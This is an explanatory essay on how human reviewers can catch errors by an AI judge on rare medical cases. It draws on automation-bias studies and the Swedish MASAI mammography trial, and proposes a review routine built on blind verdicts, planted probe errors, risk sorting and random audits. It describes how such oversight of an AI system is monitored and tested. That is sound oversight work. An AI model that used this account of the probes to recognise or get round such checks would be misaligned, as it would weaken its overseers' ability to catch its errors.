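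Choosing reviewers carefully may help as much as probes do. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. Students who did well when the letter was common also tended to do well when it was rare, with a correlation of 0.67. A developer could therefore test candidates in a short session where half the verdicts are wrong. This would suit the generalists who sort escalated cases, but for a disease with forty known patients, there may be only one specialist to choose from.

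### When the software's advice is wrong

A reviewer who sees the judge's verdict may also miss an error through automation bias, the tendency to accept what software suggests. This is similar to anchoring on a first impression, which here comes from the software.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, some deliberately wrong. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, accuracy was roughly 80% when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. Right suggestions presumably raised accuracy, so wrong suggestions probably do less harm, compared with no advice, than these drops suggest.

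Wrong advice can also change where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the software wrongly indicated that nothing was there. Eye tracking showed they also spent less time looking at the cancers.

Experience seems to offer some protection against false alerts from software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. When the software flagged aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of those scans unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without the software. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable either way. But each group produced only 30 readings with the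 software and 30 without, and even an experienced specialist may have seen a particular rare disease only once.

Training does not reliably stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training about AI, diagnosed six invented patients and could consult GPT-4o. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases for half of the physicians. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the rest. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered their scores by about 23 points on each. Warnings may not be enough either. The review of imaging tools cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable.

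The simplest way to keep the AI judge from swaying a reviewer is to hide its verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own. The reviewer still has to read the answer being judged, but can note the likely diagnoses first. Once the verdict appears, the reviewer may still change their mind for bad reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms and then saw the software's output. When their confidence changed but their classification did not, the main reason was that they trusted the software more than themselves. The developer should therefore keep the reviewer's original verdict and ask for a reason for any change.

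The reviewer should also commit in advance to a management plan for the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that when trainees rated a scan correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time.

Dratsch also suggests showing users the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Accountability seems sensible, but showing probabilities could mislead reviewers on rare cases, where an AI judge may be very confident and wrong.

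### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers planted wrong advice on purpose in these experiments, so the results don't show whether software helps or harms overall. The best evidence on that comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

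The software also marked suspicious spots on mammograms with risk scores of 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their reading. Hernström and colleagues wanted a high score to make radiologists less likely to miss a cancer, and a low score to make them less likely to raise a false alarm. With this arrangement, reviewers learn how common problems are in a pile before they see what the software has flagged.

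Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings.

Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer diagnosed afterwards, a difference that could be chance. Without AI, many of the extra cancers behind the gain in sensitivity would therefore have appeared after that follow-up period, or perhaps never.

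The radiologists often overruled the software. It labelled 1.2% of mammograms as extra high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. The trial tested the scores, the marks and the new reading arrangement together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the radiologists while they read the mammograms. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram, and any with a high enough AI score went to a group discussion even if neither had flagged it. Hernström and colleagues note that the two radiologists in that discussion could see the AI's results. This arrangement also outperformed conventional reading. A developer could copy it by having reviewers work without seeing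 the AI judge's verdict and sending every disagreement to a second expert.

### How sorting makes errors less rare

Sorting cases by risk makes problems more common in one group and even rarer in the other. In the Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of the software used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If the same was true in Sweden, where screening with AI found about 64 cancers per 10,000 women, about 56 of the 64 would be among the 720 women with a score of 10, or nearly 8% of that group. The other 8 would be among the remaining 9,280 women, fewer than one in a thousand.

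Errors also become more common among a judge's cases at each stage of escalation. In the earlier example, escalation triggers flagged 650 of 10,000 cases, and a good middle tier passed 193 of those to specialists. If the judge is wrong on half of the rare cases, these errors make up 1% of the 10,000 cases, 12% of the 650 and 37% of the 193. The specialists can therefore work under conditions closer to the laboratory session than to routine screening.

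But 28 of the errors remain among the other 9,807 cases. That rate, about 0.3%, is roughly the rate of cancer in ordinary screening, so anyone who audits these cases will face the full low-prevalence effect, and probes are most useful there. The remaining errors may also be harder to see. In the Norwegian study, only 45% of the cancers diagnosed between screenings had received a score of 10.

### Running the queue

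A workable routine has six steps:

1. Sort cases by their risk of error, and tell reviewers roughly how common errors are in the pile they are reading.
2. Have reviewers record a verdict and a recommended action before they see the judge's verdict.
3. Scatter probes through the work, with more of them in the low-risk pile, and reveal each one as soon as the reviewer has answered.
4. Give the cases with the greatest potential harm to a second reviewer, who should not see the first one's verdict.
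5. Check a random sample of the cases that nobody escalated.
6. Each month, count the planted errors that reviewers caught and the correct verdicts they rejected, separately for each type of error.

The clearest sign that reviewers are failing is that the share of planted errors they catch falls over several months. If they catch more errors but also wrongly reject more cases, they have probably become more suspicious without becoming more accurate. Shorter reading times on approved cases suggest that they are giving up sooner. If reviewers often switch to the judge's verdict once they see it, the developer should check how many of their original verdicts were right. If they catch every planted error but later test results keep revealing errors they missed, the planted errors are too easy to catch or to recognise as planted, and the developer needs new ones.
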